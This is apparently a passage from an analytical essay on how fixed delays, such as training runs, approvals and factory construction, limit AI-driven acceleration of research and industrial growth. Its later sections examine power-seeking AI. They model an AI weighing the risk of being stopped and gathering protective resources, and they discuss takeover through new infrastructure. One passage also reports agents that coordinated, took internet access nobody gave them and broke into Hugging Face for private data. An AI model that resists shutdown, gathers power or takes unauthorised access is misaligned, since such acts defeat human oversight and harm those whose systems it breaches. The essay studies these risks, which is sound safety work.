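He represents the last of these by a number, θ. At θ = 1, progress is the ordinary average of what the tasks produce, so more output from one task can make up for less from another. Lower values give the weakest tasks more weight. Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which gives the harmonic average. Amdahl's law combines the parts of a computation in the same way.

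American research spends roughly a third of its budget on machine tasks and two-thirds on people. If the machines in a laboratory with that split become infinitely productive, two-thirds of the original work remains, and by Amdahl's law the pace rises by a factor of 1/(2/3) = 1.5. The laboratory can also spend its machine budget on people instead, hiring 1.5 times as many for the remaining tasks, which raises the pace by another factor of 1.5. The two factors multiply to give Jones's limit of 2.25. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the others need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, the limit falls to 1.44.

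The gains grow quickly once AI takes over people's tasks too. If people keep a share ρ of the tasks they do now, and AI is infinitely good at everything else,

speedup = 1 / (2ρ/3)²

The square comes from moving the saved money to the remaining tasks. Jones measures progress per dollar, and his formula fits tasks that go faster when more people work on them. But if the remaining task is waiting for a mouse to grow old, the extra money doesn't help and the speedup is only 1/(2ρ/3). The last column of the table uses this stricter limit.

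| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Limit if money speeds up the rest (Jones) | Limit if money can't speed up the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 225 | 15 |

Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that makes progress ten times faster. In his model, even infinitely good AI has to take over slightly more than half of people's tasks to do this, or 85% under the stricter limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit of the same form as Jones's for an economy with unlimited computing power, where tasks that only people can do hold back the rest.

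Both columns depend on θ. Jones cites his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found a median θ of about −1. The study compared teams with different people, not different machines, so the result may not carry over to AI. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly that much. This is good evidence that a tool for one narrow task does little by itself to speed up research, but it is weaker evidence about AI that can do most of a researcher's tasks.

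Jones expects AI to multiply progress enormously in fields such as pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking. Recent results fit this. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in a single batch, and a 500,000-line program that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks. In the natural sciences, they expect AI to form hypotheses at digital speed, but they expect physical delays to limit how quickly anyone can confirm them.

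### Delays that people and organisations cause

Researchers also have to wait for permission, contracts and staff. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists ethics approvals, biosafety approvals and agreements to share data or materials, all of which can take many months. Hiring is slow, and training a scientist to work independently takes years.

These delays matter more as the rest of a project gets faster. If the ten-year project has six years of thinking, three of experiments and one of approvals, the approvals take up a tenth of it. If the thinking becomes instant, the project lasts four years and approvals take up a quarter. If better methods then halve the experiments, the project lasts two and a half years and approvals take up 40%.

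MacAskill and Moorhouse note that during the pandemic, an American advisory committee met about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Fifteen days matters little in a ten-year drug programme but a lot in an emergency. Because the notice period is a rule, people can change it, and they may be more willing to do so when it becomes the main delay.

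Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities, which they expect to keep improving quickly. They may disagree with Amodei partly because his forecast counts discoveries, while the effects also depend on people approving a new thing, paying for it and changing how they work. Amodei thinks medicine is an unusually favourable case, because people generally use a drug once it exists. Doctors can prescribe a new pill without reorganising their hospital, but a company that wants AI to run its factories may have to change almost every job in them.

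### Trammell's limit on useful research effort

In both of MacAskill and Moorhouse's equations, extra researchers always help at least a little. Trammell thinks this is implausible, because there is only so much work that researchers can usefully do at the same time. In his model,

effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, parallelization technology)

Research inputs are researchers and their equipment. "Parallelization technology" means whatever lets people or AIs divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. It might be a simulator for testing many changes at once, or software that lets AI agents share their findings.

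AI could supply far more researchers than the thousands of humans that frontier AI companies employ. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers if each uses 500,000 tokens a day, though their range is 2 million to 200 million. If the tools available at the time could coordinate only 100,000 researchers, the other 19.9 million would add nothing, and buying twice as many chips wouldn't help.

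Better tools raise the ceiling, so the outcome depends on how fast it rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases, which are easier to compare with numbers. Chan and colleagues model AI research after full automation with an equation like MacAskill and Moorhouse's:

growth rate of software quality = c × E^1.40 / A^1.01

A is the quality of AI software, E is effective research, and c is a constant. Software twice as good provides twice as much research effort, so each doubling of A makes progress 2^(1.40 − 1.01) = 1.31 times as fast. The first doubling takes about 4.5 months at today's pace, so progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. The table adds a ceiling on E, on the assumption that the ceiling already limits research at the start.

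| When software quality doubles, the ceiling | Change in the pace of progress | Time until progress is ten times faster | Trammell's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 31% faster | 17 months | Same explosion as without the ceiling |
| Rises by 80% | 13% faster | About 3 years | Slower explosion |
| Rises by 65% | None | Never | Steady exponential growth |

Small differences in how quickly coordination improves therefore change the forecast a lot, but hardly anyone has studied them. In the third case, automation could still raise the growth rate once, but the rate would not keep rising. Trammell thinks this jump is likely because copies of an AI can share their code, records and context without years of training. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

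The equation is also uncertain. An exponent of 1.40 on E means doubling the researchers would more than double the pace, which is odd if they sometimes duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates come from a period when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. They define the returns to research as the exponent on E divided by the exponent on A. This ratio must exceed one for progress to accelerate. In two of the three areas of AI research with estimates, the plausible range includes values below one.

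### Training runs and the pace of AI research

AI research is a useful test of these arguments because nothing in it has to grow or heal, and developers can use better software almost immediately. Better chips take much longer because they depend on factories. The main wait in software research appears to be the training run, in which a developer's computers process large amounts of data to produce a new model. Chan and colleagues say that a run can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence on how far such slow processes could limit AI progress.

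A developer can often finish a three-month training run in about half the time by using twice as many chips. Adding chips can't keep shortening the run, because training consists of many small updates to the model, each of which starts from the result of the last. Using more data per update eventually stops reducing the number of updates needed. After that point, as Trammell notes about experiments in general, only technological advances such as faster chips shorten the run.

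Developers have also chosen to make runs long. They could stop earlier, but a longer run on the same chips trains the model more. The disadvantage is that the run starts earlier for any given release date, with older chips and methods. Suppose that chips and methods together let a developer do G times as much useful training per day each year. A run of T years that ends on a fixed date then achieves an amount of training proportional to

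T × G^(−T)

This is largest when T = 1/ln G. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold each year. At that rate (G = 10), the best run length is about five months. For G = 100, it is about two and a half months. This calculation leaves out many practical details, but it explains why runs shouldn't keep getting longer. Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that frontier runs would probably stop lengthening by around 2027.

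Faster progress would therefore give developers a reason to shorten their training runs, and they might have to shorten them a lot. Chan and colleagues calculate that if progress were ten times faster, a year of today's progress would take about five weeks, less than half the length of a three-month run. Developers could also improve a model repeatedly after its main training, or find methods that need less training to reach the same ability, but Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

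Testing ideas on small models would also help by making experiments shorter. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but some methods work well only at large scale. Researchers have to wait for a large run to test such a method, however quickly an AI thought of it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

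Amdahl's law gives a rough limit on how much of the original time could have been spent waiting. If Anthropic doubled its pace only by doing the same steps faster, the waits it couldn't shorten took up at most half of that time. For a tenfold speedup, the limit would be a tenth. But Anthropic may also have achieved more with each training run, in which case progress could have doubled even if the waits took up more than half. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how close the company is to the limit.

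## Growth when each new factory takes time to build

Amdahl's law treats the waits in a project as fixed. Over a longer period they may shrink, because industry makes the machines that build the next factories, and better machines could build them sooner. But the better machines can't be made until the factories that produce them are built.

Economists call the delay between starting to invest in a factory and operating it **time to build**. The term comes from *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Kydland and Prescott, 1982), which added such delays to a standard growth model and fitted it to quarterly American data. In the model, a new factory takes four quarters to finish and produces nothing until then. Todd, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, notes that Kydland and Prescott based the delays on published studies of major investment projects.

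Prescott and Kydland wanted to explain booms and recessions. A one-year delay has little effect on the long-run growth of an economy that expands by 3% a year, but it matters a great deal in one that could double every year.

### A model with a fixed delay

The following model is only an illustration. Capital (factories, machines and everything else used in production) makes new capital at a rate of a per year, so with a = 1 it makes its own value in a year. Nothing wears out, nobody consumes anything, and new capital starts work τ years after someone begins making it. If K(t) is the capital at work at time t, then

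dK/dt = a × K(t − τ)

because the capital at work τ years ago made whatever starts work today. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) describes a fuller version, due to Bambi (2008), that includes consumption and wear.

If capital grows steadily, K(t) is proportional to e^(rt), where r is the growth rate. Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by e^(rt) gives

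r = a × e^(−rτ)

The doubling time is ln 2 / r.

| Delay τ | Doubling time, a = 1 | a = 10 | a = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 years | 4.8 months | 2.5 months |
| 6 months | 11.8 months | 3.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 5 weeks | 9.1 months | 1.4 months | 2 weeks |
| None | 8.3 months | 25 days | 2.5 days |

With a one-year delay, making capital a hundred times as productive raises the growth rate only about sixfold. Most of the extra output is tied up in unfinished factories. At a = 100, about 28 factories are under construction for each one in operation.

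Cutting the delay from a year to five weeks raises growth by about 60% when a is 1, but fivefold when a is 100. Once capital doubles in less than about 70% of the delay, a small percentage cut in the delay raises growth more than an equal percentage gain in productivity.

Unlike Amdahl's law, this model has no maximum speed. Capital can double several times while one factory is under construction, if enough others are already being built. But these rates apply only to steady growth. An industry that starts expanding today with nothing under construction gets no new capital for the first year, however large a is.

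### Forethought's two estimates

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought calls a rough research note, considers what happens when robots build factories that make more robots. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers first, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers, and very small machines might eventually replace the robots. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how fast the number of robots could double at first, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control the robots.

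The first method compares the value factories produce with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note misprints both as billions), so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Forethought allows for the cost of human labour and for slow construction, but thinks that running factories day and night would more than offset the labour cost. Better management by AI could then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

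With a one-year delay, the simple model gives a doubling time of two years for the original figures, as Forethought says. If capital becomes two to four times as productive, the model's doubling time falls to between 15 and 10 months. This is slightly slower than the 12 to 6 months Forethought gets by dividing the two years by the productivity gain.

The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, enough to cover a $100,000 construction cost in five months.

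Forethought considers five months too short, partly because the $100,000 covers only the use of existing factories. If a factory's cost is normally spread over ten years of output, a robot industry that doubles in one year has to pay for its new factories about ten times as fast, and one that doubles in two years has to pay five times as fast. Forethought says robots would earn six times as much in two years as in five months, though the correct figure is 4.8. The estimate still holds despite this error because factories account for only part of a robot's cost.

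Factories now take one to two years to build. Forethought thinks a five-month doubling time would require building them in weeks, about 50 times faster. It expects very large cost penalties at that speed, where costs rise steeply as build times shrink, and doubts that today's technology could do it at all.

The delay model is less demanding on this point. These robots would produce 2.4 times their value each year, and capital that productive could double in five months even with an average wait of 11 weeks. Paying for the factories is the harder problem, and the 2.4 figure does not include their cost.

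Forethought adjusts the second estimate to one or two years, then to about a year or less because AI would replace expensive human thinking. It gives this method less weight than the first. Its main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years". The last doubling of the world's robots took six years, so even doubling every few years would be much faster.

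### Cheaper robots and faster growth

Forethought then assumes that halving the cost of robots would double their growth rate. Based on experience in other industries, it expects the cost to halve after the number of robots has doubled one to five times.

Lower cost doesn't have that effect if the delay stays the same. In the model with a one-year delay, doubling a from 1 to 2 raises the growth rate by 50%, and doubling it again raises it by another 41%. Each further doubling of productivity still speeds up growth, but by a smaller percentage than the last.

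Over a long period, the delay makes a large difference. Forethought estimates that sunlight could power 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times as many as anyone has made. In its middle case, growth on that scale cuts the robots' doubling time a thousandfold, from a year to a few hours. With a one-year construction delay, the same thousandfold gain in productivity would give a doubling time of about seven weeks. To reach hours, builders would also have to make the delay much shorter, and falling costs are weak evidence that they could. Forethought's most aggressive case gives a doubling time of less than a second, which shows that this kind of extrapolation is a poor guide to construction times.

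### Doubling a whole economy

Forethought warns that its calculation covers robots but not all the other capital they need. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, tries to include that capital. It uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, together with the equipment each needs. From these it calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work and all output went into further growth. The table assumes round-the-clock operation with normal maintenance.

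| Average wait for new buildings | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 14 months |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 17 months |

The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders put in materials and machines gradually. A two-year wait therefore represents buildings that take around four years to build. This wait reduces growth by less than the simple model predicts because equipment, about half of the capital in this economy, arrives without delay.

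The doubling time is about 1.2 years with average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and some allowance for depleted mines and fuel. It could rise to 2.2 years if people also consume part of the output. Before these adjustments, running everything on nuclear power at expected 2030 costs reduces growth to 0.50 a year, almost the same effect as a two-year wait for buildings.

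These figures describe an economy already organised for growth. Construction would make up 19.5% of its output, up from 4.7% today, and machinery 17.1%, up from 1.1%. The series estimates that the United States would need several years to shift to that mix. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also predicts a doubling time of roughly a year, but it relies on the same kind of tables, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

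Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that redesigning production for fast growth, using existing methods, would lower the doubling time to between four and eight months. Some of the gain comes from using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If an economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so durability would be worth very little. Some older methods also become attractive. For example, a 1947 steel mill used more workers but less machinery per tonne than a modern one.

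The delays in the series don't include time spent waiting in a queue. For a large transformer, the series counts only the three months it takes to make one, although buyers now wait more than two years. Leaving out queues is reasonable for the long run, since a growing economy would build more transformer factories, but it is too optimistic for the first few years.

In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, some readers argue that chip production would limit overall growth because chip factories are complicated and slow to build. The author replies that an industry can compensate for long lead times by building more. Both could be right at different stages. If the economy doubles every year and a chip factory takes three years to build, builders have to start enough factories for an economy eight times today's size. The economy can do this if chips are a small share of its capital.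 But the factories needed now had to be started three years ago, and inexperienced builders may take much longer than three years.

### Fruit flies and rats as evidence

Forethought uses animal populations to estimate the upper limit on how fast robot populations could grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days in good conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought excludes bacteria, some of which double in hours, because they may be too simple to build complicated machines. It concludes that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

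*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defends the comparison on the grounds that predators, disease and food shortages limit animal populations but needn't limit machines. Engineers can also plan ahead, which evolution can't, and accept slower growth for a while to build something that will later reproduce faster. Animal populations may therefore grow well below the fastest possible rate.

A population can double in less time than its members take to develop. A fruit fly takes about ten days to grow from egg to adult. A fruit fly population that doubles every two days grows 32-fold in that time, which is possible because each female lays so many eggs. To double that quickly relative to its construction time, a machine economy would need a huge output per factory. Otherwise, it would need a very short construction time.

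Animals also start with much better materials than factories do. A laboratory fly eats yeast and sugar, which already contain most of the molecules it needs. A factory that starts from iron ore and sand has to make its steel and chips first. A fair comparison would include the time taken to grow the animals' food. If wheat gives one crop a year and 40 grains for each one sown, the grain supply can double only every ten weeks on average, so a rat colony that had to grow its own wheat could not keep doubling every six weeks.

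Flies and rats also make only more of themselves, while the machines would have to make nearly everything in a modern economy. Having a brain doesn't remove this difference, and Forethought itself suggests that an AI could send the machines instructions from outside. Animals show that complicated moving bodies can multiply within days or weeks on rich food. That is evidence against a physical law requiring a year per doubling, but only weak evidence that a steel and semiconductor industry could grow as fast.

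A comment on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* proposes starting with small engineered creatures instead of conventional industry. The creatures would multiply like flies and then combine into large biological robots, which would build ordinary factories. If anyone learned to make such creatures, they could supply labour very quickly, but the factories would still take time to build.

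### An explosion within six years

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two kinds of feedback. Better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years.

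A singularity usually means that a quantity in a model becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed delay can prevent this. In the paper's model, better software speeds up research only after a delay of D months. The software that will affect research during the next D months already exists, so progress in that period is finite. The same is true of every later period of D months.

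Growth can still become extremely fast. With Chan and colleagues' central estimates and a three-month delay, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had become ten times better would be a hundred times better 6.4 months later, and ten thousand times better 6.4 months after that. The result doesn't apply to a system that has a second feedback loop with no delay.

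Davidson and colleagues don't mention a construction delay in their abstract. They do write that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. But these bottlenecks are tasks that hold back other tasks, and a factory can take two years to build even when machines do every task. If the singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation is literally infinite, Li and colleagues' argument implies that the simulation has at least one powerful feedback loop without a fixed delay.

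Adding construction times would probably matter most for hardware. At the durations given earlier, a new chip factory takes about 41 months to build, ramp up and turn its first good wafers into packaged chips. Two rounds in a row would take about 82 months, so in six years better AI could help design one new set of factories and use their chips, but a second set would not be ready unless the builders worked faster. Software could improve much sooner on existing computers, so the early acceleration in Davidson and colleagues' scenario is easier to believe than a comparable acceleration of the physical economy.

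### Today's minimum and the physical minimum

The minimum durations so far assume the technology available at the time. Physical law also sets a minimum for any possible technology, which may be much shorter.

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets minimum times, which it calls "physics floors", for several delays, including the hardening of concrete, the curing of furnace linings and the rise in yield at a new chip factory. Most of these minimums apply only to a particular material or method. Some cements can carry a load within hours, and a builder can use steel instead. No physical law fixes how many times engineers must run wafers through a factory to raise its yield.

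Heat flow is closer to a true physical limit. The time heat takes to spread through an object grows with the square of the object's thickness. Heat takes roughly 12 days to spread through one metre of concrete and three hours to spread through ten centimetres. Engineers can't speed this up for a given block, but they can often design a thinner one.

Smaller machinery could speed up many other processes. One reader of the series estimates that a machine shop a fifth of the normal size could copy itself in about five weeks, and that small machines could multiply first and then build full-sized ones. The reader's main assumption is that most industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, with exceptions such as ovens and electric motors. Nobody has built such a shop, so the five-week figure is a guess.

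Reaching a much lower minimum also takes time, because today's slow factories have to build the first faster ones. Suppose a factory takes a year to build and each generation of factories builds the next in half the time. The construction times are then 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on, and they always total less than two years. If each generation takes 80% as long as the last, the limit is five years. The table shows how long it takes to reach factories that take less than four days to build.

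| Each generation takes | Generations needed | Total construction time | Total with 3 months of testing per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | 7 | 2.0 years | 3.7 years |
| 80% as long as the last | 21 | 5.0 years | 10.2 years |

Nobody knows whether a factory could be built in four days, or whether each generation could bring such a large improvement. If so, today's construction times would be a poor guide to industry a decade or two from now. Testing could then cause more of the delay than construction, as it does in the second row. In both cases the first new factory takes a full year, so the faster factories built later don't help anyone who needs one sooner than that.

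## What fixed delays do to an AI's chance of reaching its goal

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to gather money, computers and energy. Fixed delays might weaken that reason. If an AI already has enough of these to work as fast as the slowest steps allow, it won't finish any sooner by gathering more.

### The argument, premise by premise

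1. Resources raise an AI's chance of reaching its goal, for nearly any goal.
2. Reaching the goal takes some dependent steps that nobody can shorten below a minimum duration.
3. Once an AI can do every step in its minimum time, more resources don't bring the finish forward.
4. Resources that don't bring the finish forward hardly raise the chance of success.
5. An AI seeks resources only for the chance of success they add.
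6. Beyond some point, therefore, an AI has little reason to seek more.

The claim that resources help with nearly any goal comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) derives a more modest version, that new options can't lower the best result an AI can expect if the old options stay available on the same terms. In practice, getting resources takes time and may provoke others to respond. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) adds that treating money, energy and computing power as useful for every end is an idealisation. Fixed delays are one case where the idealisation fails, since no amount of money lets an AI observe two winters in one year.

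Even an AI that improves itself may face minimum durations. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the time for each generation of improvement arbitrarily close to zero. If that time has a minimum, growth would eventually stop speeding up.

The third premise follows almost directly from the definition of a minimum duration. The fourth is much weaker, because resources can help in ways other than speed and finishing sooner matters only in some situations.

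### With a deadline

Suppose an AI has three years to make four discoveries, each of which depends on the one before. A round of experiments takes at least six months, so six rounds fit. In each round the AI makes n attempts at the next discovery, and each attempt has a 20% chance of working. There is also a 20% chance that something all the attempts share, such as a wrong assumption, ruins the whole round. A round then succeeds with probability

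0.8 × (1 − 0.8^n)

and the AI needs at least four successes in six rounds.

| Attempts per round | Chance of meeting the deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 90% |

The argument works well for an AI that can already make 20 attempts per round, because fifty times as many would add only about one percentage point to its chance of reaching its goal. It fails for an AI that can make only one or five attempts per round, because that AI has a very strong reason to want more. If the deadline were 18 months, only three rounds would fit, and no amount of resources would help.

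Other improvements would still raise the 90% ceiling. Finding a route that took three discoveries instead of four would raise the AI's chance to 98%, as would halving the risk of a shared failure. Shortening each round to four months would raise it to 99.7%. Computing power therefore remains useful if the AI can use it to plan better experiments, but not if the AI only uses it to run more of the same ones.

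Acquiring resources also takes time. Suppose the AI can make ten attempts per round and could get enough machines to make a hundred, but the machines take a year to arrive. If it stopped work until they arrived, only four rounds would remain, and its chance of reaching its goal would fall from 77% to 41%. If it kept working in the meantime, its chance would rise to 86%.

### With no deadline

Without a deadline or any interference, the same AI eventually succeeds even with one attempt per round, though it takes 12.5 years on average, compared with 2.5 years at a hundred attempts per round. The extra machines don't raise its chance of success because this AI loses nothing by being slow. This would be true even if a round took a minute, so the six-month minimum isn't the reason.

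Fixed delays don't make resources less important to an AI that can't reach its goal without them, or to one that wants as much of something as it can get. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that cares only about the final state of its universe, which is divided into separate regions. It proves that the agent will take resources from a region it doesn't care about if it gains at least as many as it uses and can then get a better result elsewhere. A plan that reaches the same final state a thousand years later is just as good to this agent, so adding delays to the model changes nothing. The model assumes that the agent always finds the best plan, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that it can't be used to predict when a real, limited agent would start to behave this way.

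Even a tiny gain can be a reason to acquire more resources, unless acquiring them has some downside. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check that there really are 32, as long as checking has no downside. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance. The first check lowers the chance by 0.9 percentage points, and the fifth lowers it by less than one in a million. If each check also carried a one-in-a-million risk of spoiling the paperclips, the AI would stop after four.

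A delay makes a goal worth less to an impatient AI. If an AI values a result next year at 90% of the same result now, a factory that takes three years to build is worth 73% as much to it as one that is ready today. At 50% a year, the figure falls to 12.5%. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats this yearly fraction, the discount factor, as a variable between zero and one. At zero, the best policy depends only on the reward at the next step, so the AI would never build a factory for later use. At one, according to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), staying put preserves as much power as any other action.

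Fixed delays should therefore discourage short-sighted AIs more than far-sighted ones from making slow investments. But Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) predicts demand for far-sighted AIs, because people will want AI to run factories, companies and scientific experiments. It also suggests that far-sighted agents are more likely than short-sighted ones to want to keep power for a very long time, instead of giving it up once they have finished with it.

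### With a steady risk of being stopped or overtaken

Most real projects have no fixed deadline but could end at any time. The equipment may fail, the funding may stop, the operators may change their minds, or a rival may get there first. If the combined risk is steady at a rate of h per year, the chance of lasting T years is

e^(−hT)

With h at 0.1, the chance of lasting three years is about 74%.

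*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) applies the same idea in discrete time steps. If the chance of a shutdown is p at each step, an AI is still running after t steps with probability (1 − p)^t. This risk has the same effect as impatience, reducing the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − p). With γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, a reward of one unit per step is worth about 50 units in total, compared with 100 without the risk.

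| Yearly risk h | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 3 years | Lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The fourth premise fails here. Bostrom lists backup systems and defences among the ways an AI could use extra resources. Suppose the work takes three years whatever anyone spends. If spare parts or a second power supply halve the risk, an AI's chance of lasting that long still rises from 74% to 86%. Halving the risk adds about five percentage points for a one-year project, 12 for a three-year project and 24 for a ten-year project. Over this range, a longer fixed delay gives an AI more reason to acquire protective resources.

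Acquiring resources can also increase the risk. Say equipment failures account for 0.04 of the yearly 0.1 and people's decisions for 0.06. If the AI buys enough equipment to cut the risk from failures to 0.02, but the purchases alarm people and raise the risk from their decisions to 0.10, the total is 0.12 and the chance of lasting three years falls to 70%. An AI doing what its operators want faces less risk from their decisions, so it gains less from protection against them.

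### Which resources keep their value

The table shows how much each kind of resource adds for an AI that is already well supplied. In every row except the last, the goal is one that the AI either reaches or doesn't.

| Resource | With a deadline | With no deadline | With a steady risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies of the same experiment | Little | Nothing | Little |
| Knowledge that removes steps or shortens them | A lot | Nothing | A lot |
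| Spare parts and reserves | Little, unless something breaks | Nothing | A lot |
| More of what the AI is trying to produce or collect | A lot | A lot | A lot |

Fixed delays reduce the value of particular resources only after an AI has a good supply of them. It doesn't follow that an AI would stop wanting more resources in general.

Fixed delays also affect when an AI should start. Under the three-year deadline, starting one round late lowers its maximum chance of success from 90% to 74%. Under a steady risk, each year of waiting reduces the remaining chance by about a tenth, unless the wait shortens the work by more than a year or makes it safer. A fixed delay also protects whoever is ahead, because a rival that starts a year late can't make up that year by spending more, though it may be able to copy the leader's results. With no deadline and no risk, waiting doesn't reduce an AI's chance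 of reaching its goal.

Waiting for faster computers before starting a long calculation can make it finish sooner, a result by Gottbrath and colleagues that Sandberg (2018) mentions in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*. If a calculation would take ten years on today's computers and computers double in speed every two years, starting it 3.6 years from now means finishing about 6.5 years from now. Waiting doesn't shorten a physical process that takes a fixed time, such as a winter, so an AI in a hurry should start its slow physical steps early and may do better to leave its longest calculations until later.

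Delay also favours methods that need no new physical infrastructure. If there is a 10% chance each year that something goes wrong, a method that takes one month and works three times in four is about as good as one that takes three years and would otherwise always work, because the one-month method leaves little time for things to go wrong.

Sandberg points out that a faster computer makes no difference if a secret will probably leak within a few years and the computer could crack it only several half-lives later. Similarly, at a yearly risk of 0.1, shortening a project from 30 years to 25 raises its chance of surviving only from 5% to 8%.

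### Whether an AI would pursue what is useful

The fifth premise assumes that an AI has one goal and seeks whatever helps it reach that goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals could likewise leave useful resources alone, with or without fixed delays.

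Thorstad discusses an example involving a fixed delay, in which Stuart Russell imagines an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives tumours to everyone alive so that it can run a huge number of trials at once. In the deadline model, this AI can make only one attempt per round and is trying to get many more. Thorstad replies that language models understand what people mean by such a request. He put the case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused on moral grounds.

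A model's answers in a chat are weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with a task to finish. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated, got internet access without authorisation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. The incident shows that agents sometimes take access nobody gave them, and these agents didn't have to wait for a factory to do it. It doesn't show that AI would seek power over humanity.

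### Whether slow physical steps make people safer

Slow steps may give people time to notice a problem and respond. Forethought says that, other things being equal, AI could overthrow humanity sooner if industry grew faster, because many routes to a takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. If that infrastructure takes two years to build, people have up to two years to notice it and object.

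But people can use that time only if they act quickly enough. Sandberg describes two speed differences that widen as computers get faster: a "cybernetic gap" between a computation and whatever controls it, and an "ethical gap" between the computation and the humans whose values it should serve. He compares the problem to an empire that loses a province if its army arrives after the rebels have dug in. If a government took six months to notice a dangerous two-year project, a year to decide what to do and another year to do it, it would finish six months too late. With a plan agreed in advance, it might decide in a month and finish five months early.

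Automatic controls can respond faster than people. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far, but Sandberg points out that these stop only the kinds of event somebody described beforehand. Governments can also require delays so that the people in charge can keep up, as some have proposed for very fast share trading.

Defences may be slower than threats. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Faster design would have brought Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine forward very little, because the trials came afterwards.

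Suppose a new threat appears every two years and each defence takes a year of physical work. People would then lack a defence half the time. If AI cut the interval between threats to four months but defences still took a year, about three threats would always have no defence ready.

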